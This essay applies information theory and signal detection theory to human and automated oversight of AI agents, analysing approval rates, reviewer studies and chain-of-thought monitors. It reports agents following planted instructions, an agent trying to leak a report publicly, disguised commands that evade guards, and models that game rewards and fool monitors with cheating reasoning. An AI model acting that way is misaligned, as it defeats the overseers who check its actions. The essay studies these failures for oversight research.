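# Human oversight of AI outputs as a noisy communication channel

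## What does it mean to treat oversight as a noisy channel?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Software now does some of this work, so an overseer may be a human reviewer or an automated monitor, usually another AI model. The overseer has only the model's output to go on, and must infer from it something the output only partly shows, such as whether a piece of code is safe to run. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to analyse telegraph and telephone lines, gives a way to measure how much information is lost in that inference.

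Suppose a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs code on a user's computer, proposes the command `git push origin main`, which uploads a project's code to a server. The user reads the line and clicks "approve". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked like this by default until August 2026, when an automated check took over on the company's individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the same push can be routine if it goes to the team's private repository and a leak if it goes to a public one. The line on the screen is identical in both cases because "origin" is only a nickname for an address stored elsewhere on the machine.

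Oversight involves four variables in sequence: what is true of the command (X), the text on the screen (T), the person's understanding of that text (U) and the verdict (V).

X → T → U → V

Each arrow is a channel, a process that turns a message into a received signal with some probability of error. At the first arrow, the text leaves out facts that determine whether an action is dangerous. This happens with the push and with `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes and is harmless if there are none. Anthropic's automated check now looks up the state of the repository before judging such a command, because the command alone doesn't show whether any work would be lost.

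At the second arrow, the reader may miss an answer in the text because of how it is written. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assembled 125 agent actions to test automated guards, and 23 of them hide or disguise their purpose. One is a delete command written in base64, an encoding that makes ordinary text look like a random string. The string contains the full command, but hardly anyone could read it by eye. Tired readers can miss things in plainer text too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

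The last arrow reduces whatever the person has understood to one of two buttons. Someone with a vague doubt and a deadline clicks the same button as someone with no doubt. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and in an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. You can't tell from a figure like that which arrow failed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes two of the possibilities. The check may let a false claim through even when the person does it properly, which calls for a better check. Or the check may be sound but the person carries it out wrongly, which calls for an easier one.

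### What the overseer is trying to recover

Shannon's theory starts from a message that somebody sends. In oversight, it is less obvious what the message is. It could be the claim in the text, such as "this command uploads this file to that address". It could be the process that produced the text, for instance whether the agent proposed the command to finish its task or because a web page it had read contained a planted instruction. Or it could be a property that the overseer cares about, such as "this command is dangerous" or "this solution is correct".

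In an incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped the command. A reader could have understood both the claim (publish this report there) and the process (the first route failed, so the agent tried another) without realizing that publishing the report would leak it. Conversely, an agent could obey a planted instruction and happen to propose something harmless.

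Experiments on oversight mostly use the property, because measuring how much an overseer recovers requires knowing the right answer in every case. Anthropic's testers each saw one prompt in which the researchers had replaced the text with a clearly dangerous command, so the correct verdict was known without anyone having to decide what the agent had in mind. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) make the same choice in the mathematics of *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, where the target is an attribute of the model's final output, such as whether its code merely tricks the tests that are supposed to check it. For the process, experimenters have no known right answer to compare against. The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, looks like a record of the process, but it is another output and may not match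 what actually produced the answer. The claim is easier to identify, but the leaked report shows that a claim can be accurate and still irrelevant.

Once a property is chosen, somebody must label the cases for it, and labellers disagree. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, who sorted the 125 actions into safe, needing approval, and to be blocked. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones, but a measured error rate for "risky" always depends partly on the labellers' idea of risk.

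The definition that Anwar and colleagues use also assumes that the prompt and output together determine whether the output has the property. This is true for code that tricks its tests but not for `git push`, where the property depends on a fact about the world that appears in neither the prompt nor the output.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* sets meaning aside at the start and, for engineering purposes, treats a message as one selected from a set of possible messages. This suits a property like "dangerous or safe", which has two possible values, each with some probability.

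Entropy measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone looks. For a variable X whose values have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

in bits. A yes/no question with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 16 equally likely options has 4 bits. If only one command in a hundred is dangerous, the entropy of "is this one dangerous?" is about 0.08 bits, because the answer is nearly always no.

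Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average after someone has seen Y. Shannon's word for it is equivocation. Mutual information is the difference between the two, the amount by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Treating oversight as a noisy channel means measuring how much a reviewer's verdicts reveal about the outputs, which counting mistakes doesn't do. Shannon gives the example of a line that sends 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. The line transmits 919 bits a second, not 990, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If each digit were equally likely to arrive right or wrong, half would still be correct, but the line would transmit no information, and the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin. Similarly, if 1% of commands are dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything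 is right 99% of the time, but the verdicts carry zero bits about which commands are dangerous.

Channel capacity is the most mutual information that a channel can carry per use, taking the best case over all ways of choosing what goes in. MacKay (2003), in a textbook introduction to the subject, works with the simplest noisy channel, which flips each binary digit with probability f. Its capacity is

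C = 1 − H₂(f), where H₂(f) = f log₂ (1/f) + (1 − f) log₂ (1/(1 − f))

For f = 0.1 the two terms of H₂ are 0.33 and 0.14, which add up to 0.47, so the capacity is about 0.53 bits, little more than half the one bit that an error-free channel carries. A reviewer who errs on one command in ten behaves like this channel if the mistakes are equally likely in both directions, that is, if the reviewer flags 90% of bad outputs (the detection rate) and 10% of good ones (the false-alarm rate).

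The reviewer does even that well only when half of the commands are dangerous. Suppose instead that the base rate, the share of outputs that are bad before anyone checks, is 1%. With the same two rates, the reviewer now supplies about 0.025 bits per verdict, less than a third of the 0.08 bits of uncertainty about each command. Most of the reviewer's flags fall on harmless commands because there are so many of them.

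### Two limits that no overseer escapes

The data-processing inequality concerns chains like the one from command to verdict. Suppose that each item in the chain depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it, so that the verdict, for instance, depends on the command only through what the reviewer understood. Then

I(X;V) ≤ I(X;U) ≤ I(X;T)

No later step can add information about the source, so even a skilled reviewer cannot learn from the text what it does not contain, and a careful sign-off procedure cannot recover what the reviewer missed.

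Losses also accumulate. If each of the three arrows behaved like MacKay's channel and flipped the answer 10% of the time, at most 0.53 bits would get through the first, 0.32 through the first two and 0.20 through all three, and the final verdict would be wrong in about 24% of cases. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies the inequality to people who give feedback on a model's answers, treating them as two channels in sequence. The first runs from what they value to what they judge, and the second from what they judge to what they express. Together they can carry no more than the channel with the lower capacity, and Cao warns that they will generally carry less.

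A reviewer facing two thousand lines of code is often better off with a good summary, even though a summary computed from the code cannot contain more information about X than the code does, and usually contains less. The data processing inequality allows this because it limits the information available, and a real reader does not use all of it. Reading the original and reading the summary are separate chains that start from the same text T. In both, the reader gets at most I(X;T) about X, but the inequality does not determine which chain gives the reader more.

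Decoding the base64 in Turan's disguised delete command adds no information in Shannon's sense, since anyone with the right software could do it, but it takes the reader from almost no understanding to a nearly complete one. Anwar and colleagues describe a corresponding shortfall in automated monitors. An ideal monitor would extract everything the text holds about the property being monitored, but an actual one extracts less because it misreads the model's reasoning or misjudges whether the output it expects has the property, and the two errors add up.

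The data processing inequality limits tools that only rewrite the text, but not tools that bring in new facts, such as a lookup of whether the destination of a push is public. Shannon calculated how much outside information is needed to correct errors. He considered an observer who sees both the original message and the garbled one and sends corrections over a separate channel. These corrections can remove all but an arbitrarily small share of the errors if the channel's capacity equals the equivocation, but not if it is smaller. For the reviewer who errs one time in ten, with safe and dangerous commands equally common, the required capacity is 0.47 bits per command.

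Fano's inequality, from the early 1950s, turns missing information into a minimum error rate. Suppose that the answer is one of M equally likely options and that the overseer has received I bits about which one it is. Then

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

The overseer began with log₂ M bits of uncertainty and has log₂ M − I left. After the overseer guesses, learning whether the guess is wrong and, if so, which other option is right would remove the remaining uncertainty. The first fact provides at most 1 bit. The second provides at most log₂ M bits and is needed only when the guess is wrong, so it adds at most P(error) × log₂ M bits on average. Therefore log₂ M − I is at most 1 + P(error) × log₂ M, and rearranging gives the bound.

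Suppose a flaw is in one of 16 files, each equally likely, and the reviewer has learned 1 bit of information about which one. Since log₂ 16 = 4, the reviewer's error rate is at least 1 − (1 + 1)/4, or 50%, however well they use that bit. For many ways of receiving the bit, the error rate is much higher. If the bit is the answer to a single yes/no question, for example, the reviewer can only ever name one of two files, and will be wrong in at least 14 of 16 cases.

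For a yes/no property, M is 2 and the formula's lower bound on the error rate is zero or less, which is useless. The bound is too loose because the formula rounds the entropy of "was the guess wrong?" up to a full bit. Keeping the exact entropy gives H₂(P(error)) ≥ H(X|Y). For the reviewer with 0.47 bits of remaining uncertainty, this gives an error rate of at least 10%, the rate the example assumed. Cao uses the general form to bound how well a model can learn from human feedback.

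### Where the analogy strains

Shannon's best-known theorem is that, at any rate below a noisy channel's capacity, a good enough code can make errors as rare as desired. MacKay illustrates it with a disk drive that corrupts 10% of its bits. Writing every bit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate to about 3%. Reaching one error in 10¹⁵ by repetition alone takes about sixty drives. By Shannon's theorem, two drives are enough if they are large, because a rate of one half is below the capacity of 0.53. I think Shannon's measures of information loss carry over to oversight much better than this theorem does, so the theorem is weak grounds for expecting near-perfect results from fallible reviewers.

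 The reason lies in the conditions of the theorem.

In MacKay's scheme, an engineer designs the encoder and decoder as a pair, and the decoder works because it is built to use the redundancy that the encoder adds. A model and its reviewer are matched much more loosely, through a shared natural language. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) argues that Shannon's framework takes the encoding and decoding rules as known and fixed, so it cannot determine whether a receiver has reconstructed the sender's intended meaning. In the extreme case where a model has learned to hide its reasoning in innocent-looking text, the best monitor is a copy of the same model because, as Anwar and colleagues explain, the copy is the only reader that already has the code.

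The theorem also assumes that the sender wants the message to arrive. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen 7B, a small open language model, on hard mathematics problems with a planted loophole that gave any negative answer the same reward as a correct one. A monitor checked the chain of thought for cheating, and its judgement counted towards the reward. The model learned to produce genuine-looking reasoning followed by a cheating answer. Channel capacity is defined for fixed error probabilities, but here training favoured the messages that this monitor misjudges, so an error rate measured before such training is a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

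Even without such pressure, an overseer's mistakes depend on the content. MacKay's channel is equally likely to flip a 0 or a 1, but reviewers misjudge commands that look alarming and are safe, or look safe and are not. Turan's test set deliberately includes both kinds. Shannon distinguished noise, which varies from one transmission to the next, from distortion, which always changes a given signal in the same way. A receiver can undo distortion as long as no two signals come out alike. But a reviewer who approves every `git push` on sight gives a safe push and a leak the same verdict. This error is systematic, so asking the same reviewer again will not remove it.

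Reviewer fatigue weakens the analogy less. Turan models a reviewer who becomes less reliable after being asked to decide on too many actions. Shannon's definition of a noisy channel already allows error probabilities to depend on the channel's current state, which can change with each symbol.

Measuring oversight in bits also doesn't account for how harmful each error is. If half of all commands are dangerous, an overseer who flags every dangerous command and half of the safe ones conveys 0.31 bits per verdict, the same as one who flags half of the dangerous commands and none of the safe ones. Turan assigns a penalty of 50 to letting through an action that should have been blocked and 1 to a false alarm, so the second overseer's average penalty is fifty times the first's.

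An AI's output can influence the overseer in other ways even when the overseer's verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) considers procedures in which the overseer reaches the right conclusion from locally accurate statements. The transcript can still steer how the overseer interprets the evidence, or affect later judgments. If we model the channel by tracking only the property under test, we would count such a case as a complete success.

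Researchers still use these tools, often for the uncooperative case. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a section of the research agenda for the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) Alignment Project, calls for provable limits on how much a model can hide in ordinary-looking text, and for proofs of whether paraphrasing or monitoring the text would reduce that amount. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures the mutual information between a designer's real goal and the stand-in goal given to an AI system, and argues that safe behaviour would require the designer to supply an impractically large number of bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses the data-processing inequality for defence. It places a fixed filter between a model and the computer's interfaces that lets through only a short list of outputs, and the length of that list caps how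 much a manipulated model can leak with each message.

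## How much does one human approval tell us?

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may be right, but careful reviewers could produce much the same rate. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses every dangerous command and 2% of the safe ones approves about 97% of all commands. So does a reviewer who refuses 3% at random without reading any. Because 99% of commands in this example are safe, the approval rate mostly reflects how people treat safe commands.

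If dangerous commands were more common, a high approval rate would show that the reviewer was letting some through, but not why. If 10% of commands were dangerous, anyone who approved 97% of all commands would let through at least 70% of the dangerous ones. The reviewer might recognise every dangerous command and refuse only the worst, or might be unable to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. A reviewer who sees the danger needs a reason to refuse more often, while one who can't see it needs better information or more skill.

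In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors left 143 of 960 AI-drafted clinic notes unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. The drafts may have been good, or the doctors may have skimmed them.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s partly to study radar operators, separates the two faults. In this theory, each command gives the reviewer an impression of danger that can be weak or strong. Dangerous commands make stronger impressions on average, but some safe commands seem more dangerous than some dangerous ones. The reviewer flags any command whose impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions that dangerous and safe commands make. Response bias is the position of the threshold, which determines how readily the reviewer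 flags commands.

If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, both quantities can be worked out from the detection rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell the two kinds of output apart. The reviewer is reluctant to flag outputs when c is positive and inclined to flag them when c is negative.

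A reviewer who flags 90% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. A second reviewer who is equally good at telling bad outputs from good ones, but much more reluctant to flag, might flag 50% of the bad outputs and 0.5% of the good ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.56 and a c of about 1.28. If 1% of outputs are bad, the first reviewer approves 89% of all outputs and the second approves 99%, so someone who saw only the approval rates would probably think the second reviewer was careless.

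Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that oversight is effective only if it reliably detects errors, and that the theory helps distinguish features of the task, system and person that change sensitivity from those that change the tendency to report an error. They also apply it to unfair outputs, for which nobody can compute a detection rate without first choosing a standard of fairness. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises research on human-AI interaction for focusing on accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, because neither shows whether a design has moved the person's threshold.

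An experiment on automated monitors shows how far a threshold can move by itself. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. Half of the recommendations broke one criterion, and the customer reviews shown always included the one that revealed the error. They varied how fully the recommender described its own checking, from no description to a long walk through every criterion. Pooled over the five monitors, the detection rate stayed between 99.3% and 100%. But the most susceptible monitor rejected 58% of the correct recommendations with no description and 96% with the most elaborate one.

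If that monitor caught every planted error in both conditions, each of its verdicts supplied about 0.25 bits at the start and 0.02 bits at the end. A monitor that rejects nearly everything conveys almost as little information as a reviewer who approves nearly everything. Counting only the errors caught would hide the drop in information and make the monitor look excellent throughout.

### One dangerous command per session

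To measure how often people who approve commands detect harmful ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew the project only as a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They worked in a purpose-built test environment, where a planted command appeared partway through each session and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command never ran anything harmful.

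The 13.6% detection rate comes from 143 refusals among the 1,053 testers, so chance alone would move it by only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The refusal rate also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic did not report how often testers refused safe commands, so the decline has two possible explanations. If they refused 3% of safe commands throughout, their d′ fell from about 0.93 to 0.24, and by the end they could hardly tell a dangerous command from a safe one. If their refusals of safe commands instead fell from 3% to 0.5%, their sensitivity stayed the same and they became less willing to refuse anything. Anthropic also did not say how it chose when the dangerous command appeared. If the timing was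 not random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

Production data suggests that users are not reluctant to refuse in general, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, against 3% of permission prompts. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as wanting a different design, and far more plans than commands may deserve rejection. The 97% approval rate for permission prompts also excludes decisions that users no longer make. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

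Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making its automated check the default, so it had an interest in a poor result for human review. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and developers guarding their own projects may look harder. But the planted commands should have been easier to catch than real ones, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, while real ones are often ambiguous. Anthropic conceded in an earlier post that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The 13.6% therefore describes ordinary clicking by people with little at stake, and careful review could be much better.

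### The information in one approval

To work out how much we learn from a single verdict, we need a base rate, a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. The study gives only the detection rate. We assume that 1% of commands are dangerous, and we use the production rejection rate of 3% as the false-alarm rate. The 3% is an imperfect substitute because it comes from different people and includes any dangerous commands they refused.

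Out of 10,000 commands, 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe. The reviewer refuses about 14 of the dangerous ones and 297 of the safe ones. That leaves 9,689 approved commands, of which 86 are dangerous. An approval therefore lowers the chance that a command is dangerous from 1% to 0.89%, or by about a tenth.

A refusal changes more. Of the 311 refused commands, 14 are dangerous, so the chance rises from 1% to 4.4%, although about 22 of every 23 refusals still fall on safe commands. Mutual information averages over both outcomes. The uncertainty before the verdict is 0.0808 bits. After an approval, which happens 96.9% of the time, it is 0.0735 bits, and after a refusal, 0.259 bits. (A refusal leaves the observer less sure than before, because a 4.4% chance of danger is less of a foregone conclusion than a 1% chance.) So

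I(X;V) = 0.0808 − (0.969 × 0.0735 + 0.031 × 0.259) ≈ 0.0015 bits

The verdict removes less than 2% of the uncertainty about whether the command is dangerous. After 50 or more prompts, when detection has fallen to 5%, the same calculation gives about 0.0001 bits, and an approval lowers the chance of danger from 1% to 0.98%.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. With the same detection and false-alarm rates:

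| Base rate | Chance of danger after approval | Chance of danger after refusal | Information in the verdict | Uncertainty beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89% | 4.4% | 0.0015 bits | 0.081 bits |
| 10% | 9.0% | 33% | 0.013 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 47% | 82% | 0.029 bits | 1 bit |

The bits per verdict grow about twentyfold from the top row to the bottom one, mainly because there is more uncertainty to remove. The share removed stays under 3%. An approval is weak evidence of safety at every base rate because it only multiplies the odds of danger by 0.89. That factor is the proportion of dangerous commands the reviewer approves (0.864) divided by the proportion of safe ones (0.97). Even if the reviewer approved every safe command, the factor would only fall to 0.864.

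So the doubtful 3% false-alarm rate matters little for approvals. With no false alarms, an approval would lower the chance of danger from 1% to 0.87% instead of 0.89%. The rate matters much more for refusals, because with no false alarms a refusal would prove the command was dangerous. The information per verdict would then rise to about 0.009 bits. If reviewers refused safe commands as often as dangerous ones, 13.6% of the time, the verdict would give no information about danger.

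In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real, harmless tool calls by Anthropic employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. By the same arithmetic, if 1% of actions are dangerous, a pass from a monitor with those error rates lowers the chance of danger to about 0.17%. Each verdict carries about 0.05 bits, roughly 35 times as much as the tester's. This ratio is rough because the 52 actions are a small sample and the comparison mixes them with a different set of dangerous commands.

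#### Would it help to refuse more often?

If the reviewer is just too reluctant to refuse commands, an instruction to be stricter should help. Whether the threshold for refusing is too high depends on the stakes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best threshold from the base rate, the detector's sensitivity, and how good or bad each outcome is. Under Turan's penalties of 50 for letting through a dangerous action and 1 for a false alarm, it is worth refusing any command with more than a 1 in 51 chance (about 2%) of being dangerous.

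The assumed rates, 13.6% of dangerous commands caught and 3% of safe ones refused, correspond to a d′ of 0.78 and a c of 1.49, so this reviewer is poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and reluctant to refuse. With the same sensitivity and the ideal threshold, which is lower, the reviewer would catch 31% of dangerous commands and refuse 10% of safe ones. Over 1,000 commands, 10 of them dangerous, the total penalty would be about 445, compared with 462 at the reviewer's current threshold and 500 for approving everything.

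More than doubling the detection rate thus reduces the penalty by less than 4%, because the extra false alarms cancel most of the gain. Under these assumptions, most of the penalty comes from low sensitivity, and telling people to refuse more often would achieve little. This conclusion depends on the borrowed false-alarm rate. If testers refused only 0.5% of safe commands, their sensitivity would be about twice as high and a stricter threshold would reduce the penalty much more.

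### Reviewers who caught more

Two studies from 2026 measured both rates in the same people, and their reviewers did much better. In the first, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an AI agent. Half of the actions were unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it built several steps earlier from the raw invoices.

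Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions and 91.7% of the harmless ones. A second group also saw the action's exact arguments, and a third saw those arguments plus the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, rearranged so that one statement described the action's combined effect. This group approved 24.2% of the unsafe actions and 85.8% of the harmless ones.

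d′ rises from 1.26 in the first group to 1.77 in the fourth, and c falls from 0.75 to 0.19. The volunteers with more evidence were better at telling the actions apart and also more willing to refuse. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The rearrangement lowered unsafe approvals by a further 8 points, but the uncertainty interval on that difference includes zero. The fourth group also took about twice as long per decision as the first, with a median of 33 seconds against 16.

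The second study in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on every action let through 40.3% of these (96 of 238) and approved 94.1% of the actions that the day's tasks required.

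The table uses a base rate of 1% for all these groups, as if they would behave the same way when dangerous actions are rare.

| Reviewers | Bad actions refused | Good actions refused | d′ | Chance of danger after approval | Information in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 3% (assumed) | 0.78 | 0.89% | 0.0015 bits |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.60% | 0.007 bits |
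| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.28% | 0.014 bits |
| Yan, approval of every action | 59.7% | 5.9% | 1.81 | 0.43% | 0.015 bits |

They probably would not behave the same way. Unsafe actions made up half of what Hossain's volunteers saw and 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day, but each of Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command among ordinary prompts. Participants in the first two studies also had nothing to do but approve or refuse, while Anthropic's testers were busy writing code. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. The lower rows are better read as what reviewers can do when they are looking for unsafe actions, and the top row as closer to what happens when they are not.

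A detection rate also depends on whether the reviewers agree with the experimenter about what counts as bad. Yan classed a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but 30 of the 34 participants approved it. Many of them presumably understood the call and didn't mind it. Only 7 allowed the assistant to post publicly that the user was travelling. Without the phone call, the share of overreach that participants approved drops from 40% to 32%.

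Physicians who consult an AI face a harder judgement, because a wrong diagnosis can look as reasonable as a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases and the option of reading ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the other half. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without deliberate errors, the physicians who were given errors were right in about 62% of the cases that contained them.

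*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a simulated test in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was correct to 45.5% when it was wrong, and the least experienced radiologists' share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

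Reviewers catch errors more easily when the errors contradict what they know first-hand. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes that found one invented passage, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it. One passage and six physicians are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the contrast with the mammograms is large.

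Whether programmers catch an error also depends on what kind of error it is. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes defective code that failed the checks, and sometimes defective code that passed them. Participants readily caught the defects that made the checks fail but often missed the others, after running generic tests that could not have exposed the problem or misreading evidence that did. They were often highly confident when they missed a defect, so asking how sure they were would have done little to separate their sound approvals from their mistaken ones.

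## When does a model's text contain what an overseer needs to know?

The programmers who missed defective code could see the whole program, and a better test would have exposed the fault. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought has less information. It must judge from the reasoning what the model is about to do, and the reasoning may leave out the one fact it needs to judge correctly. Anwar and colleagues work out how much such a monitor can learn at best and why real monitors learn less.

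### The most that reading can add

The analysis has four variables. X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought, O is the final answer or action, and Y is the property the overseer cares about, such as "this code cheats on its tests". (In the earlier chain from command to verdict, X stood for the truth about the command.) The model writes Z after reading X and then produces O from both. Y depends only on X and O.

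Picture two ideal overseers who know the model's habits exactly and always make the best possible guess about Y. One sees only the prompt, and the other sees the prompt and the chain of thought. The second overseer's advantage in accuracy, δ, obeys

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

Here I(Y;Z|X) is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the property for someone who already knows the prompt. It is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the chain of thought provides 0.02 nats, reading it raises accuracy by at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

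The proof starts from how much a text changes the overseer's probabilities. Suppose the overseer puts the chance of cheating at 50% given the prompt alone, and at 60% after reading the chain of thought. The chance of cheating rises by 10 points and the chance of honest code falls by 10, a total change of 20 points. The gain in accuracy cannot exceed that total. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the total change is at most the square root of twice the information that the text supplied. Averaging over all the texts the model might write gives the bound, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

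The bound can be halved. When one answer gains probability, the others must lose the same amount, so accuracy can rise by at most half of the total change in probability. In the example, the rise from 50% to 60% is half of that total. The tighter cap is √(I/2), or 10 percentage points for 0.02 nats. This is almost exact, since a text that turns a 50% guess into a 60% one supplies 0.0201 nats.

The same amount of information can also be less useful. When half of all commands are dangerous, a verdict from one of Anthropic's testers also provides about 0.02 nats (the 0.029 bits calculated earlier), but someone who always followed the verdict would be right only about 55% of the time.

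If bad outputs are rare, reading a model's text may not improve an overseer's accuracy even when the text is informative. If 1% of actions are dangerous and the most alarming chain of thought raises the chance to 30%, the best guess is still "safe" every time, with or without the text. Accuracy is a poor measure here because the text is useful to an overseer who refuses anything with more than a 2% chance of danger, the threshold implied by Turan's penalties.

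### Reasoning about the wrong part of the output

Whether the reasoning has anything to do with the output at all is a looser question, and I(O;Z|X) measures the answer. One equation links the two quantities:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The left side is all the information the reasoning contains about the output. The first term on the right is the part that bears on the property, and the second term is the rest. Neither term can be negative, so if the left side is zero, the reasoning contains no information about the property and reading it cannot help. But the left side can be large even when the first term is zero.

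Suppose a coding agent must write a script to compile sales figures and decide where the script sends the result. It has eight equally likely methods and two equally likely destinations, one inside the company and one outside, and the choice of method has no bearing on the destination. The agent's chain of thought works out the method in detail and never mentions the destination. A reader learns log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the output, but nothing about whether the script sends data outside the company, and can still guess that correctly only half the time. The equation becomes 3 = 0 + 3, with 0 bits about this property and 3 about the rest of the output. The same text would be very useful for judging whether the script would run slowly, because that depends on the method.

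This is why a training reward built on I(O;Z|X), which Anwar and colleagues go on to propose, does not guarantee that the text will reveal any particular property. In their own experiments, they trained Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google, to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. They rewarded the model whenever the translation compiled, and neither rewarded nor penalised the reasoning. The model learned to submit statements that compile without capturing the original, such as a theorem consisting only of "true". Their estimate of I(O;Z|X) fell only from 0.031 to 0.025, while the accuracy of a monitor that read the problem and the reasoning fell from 73% to 17%. By the end, 83% of the outputs were cheating, so the monitor would have scored the same 17% by passing everything.

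The collapse doesn't prove that the reasoning had stopped carrying information about cheating. The monitor may have failed to use what was there.

### Where a real monitor loses accuracy

An ideal reader of a chain of thought does two things. It works out how likely each possible output is, given the prompt and the reasoning. Then it judges whether each of those outputs has the property, and averages the judgements:

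P(Y|X,Z) = Σ π(O|X,Z) × g(Y|X,O), summed over all outputs O

where π is the model's true behaviour and g the true judgement. A real monitor has only its own prediction q in place of π and its own judgement v in place of g.

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the error each replacement introduces. KL(p‖q) is the average of ln(p/q) over cases drawn from p. It is zero when q equals p and grows as q gives less probability to cases that happen often.

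To see how the costs combine, consider an output together with its verdict. The true probability of the pair is π × g, and the monitor's estimate is q × v. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the divergence between the two splits into a term that compares π with q and a term that compares g with v. The monitor reports only the verdict, and by the data-processing inequality, dropping the output from the pair cannot make the divergence larger. Averaged over prompts and reasoning, this gives

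monitor's divergence from the ideal ≤ KL(π‖q) + KL(g‖v)
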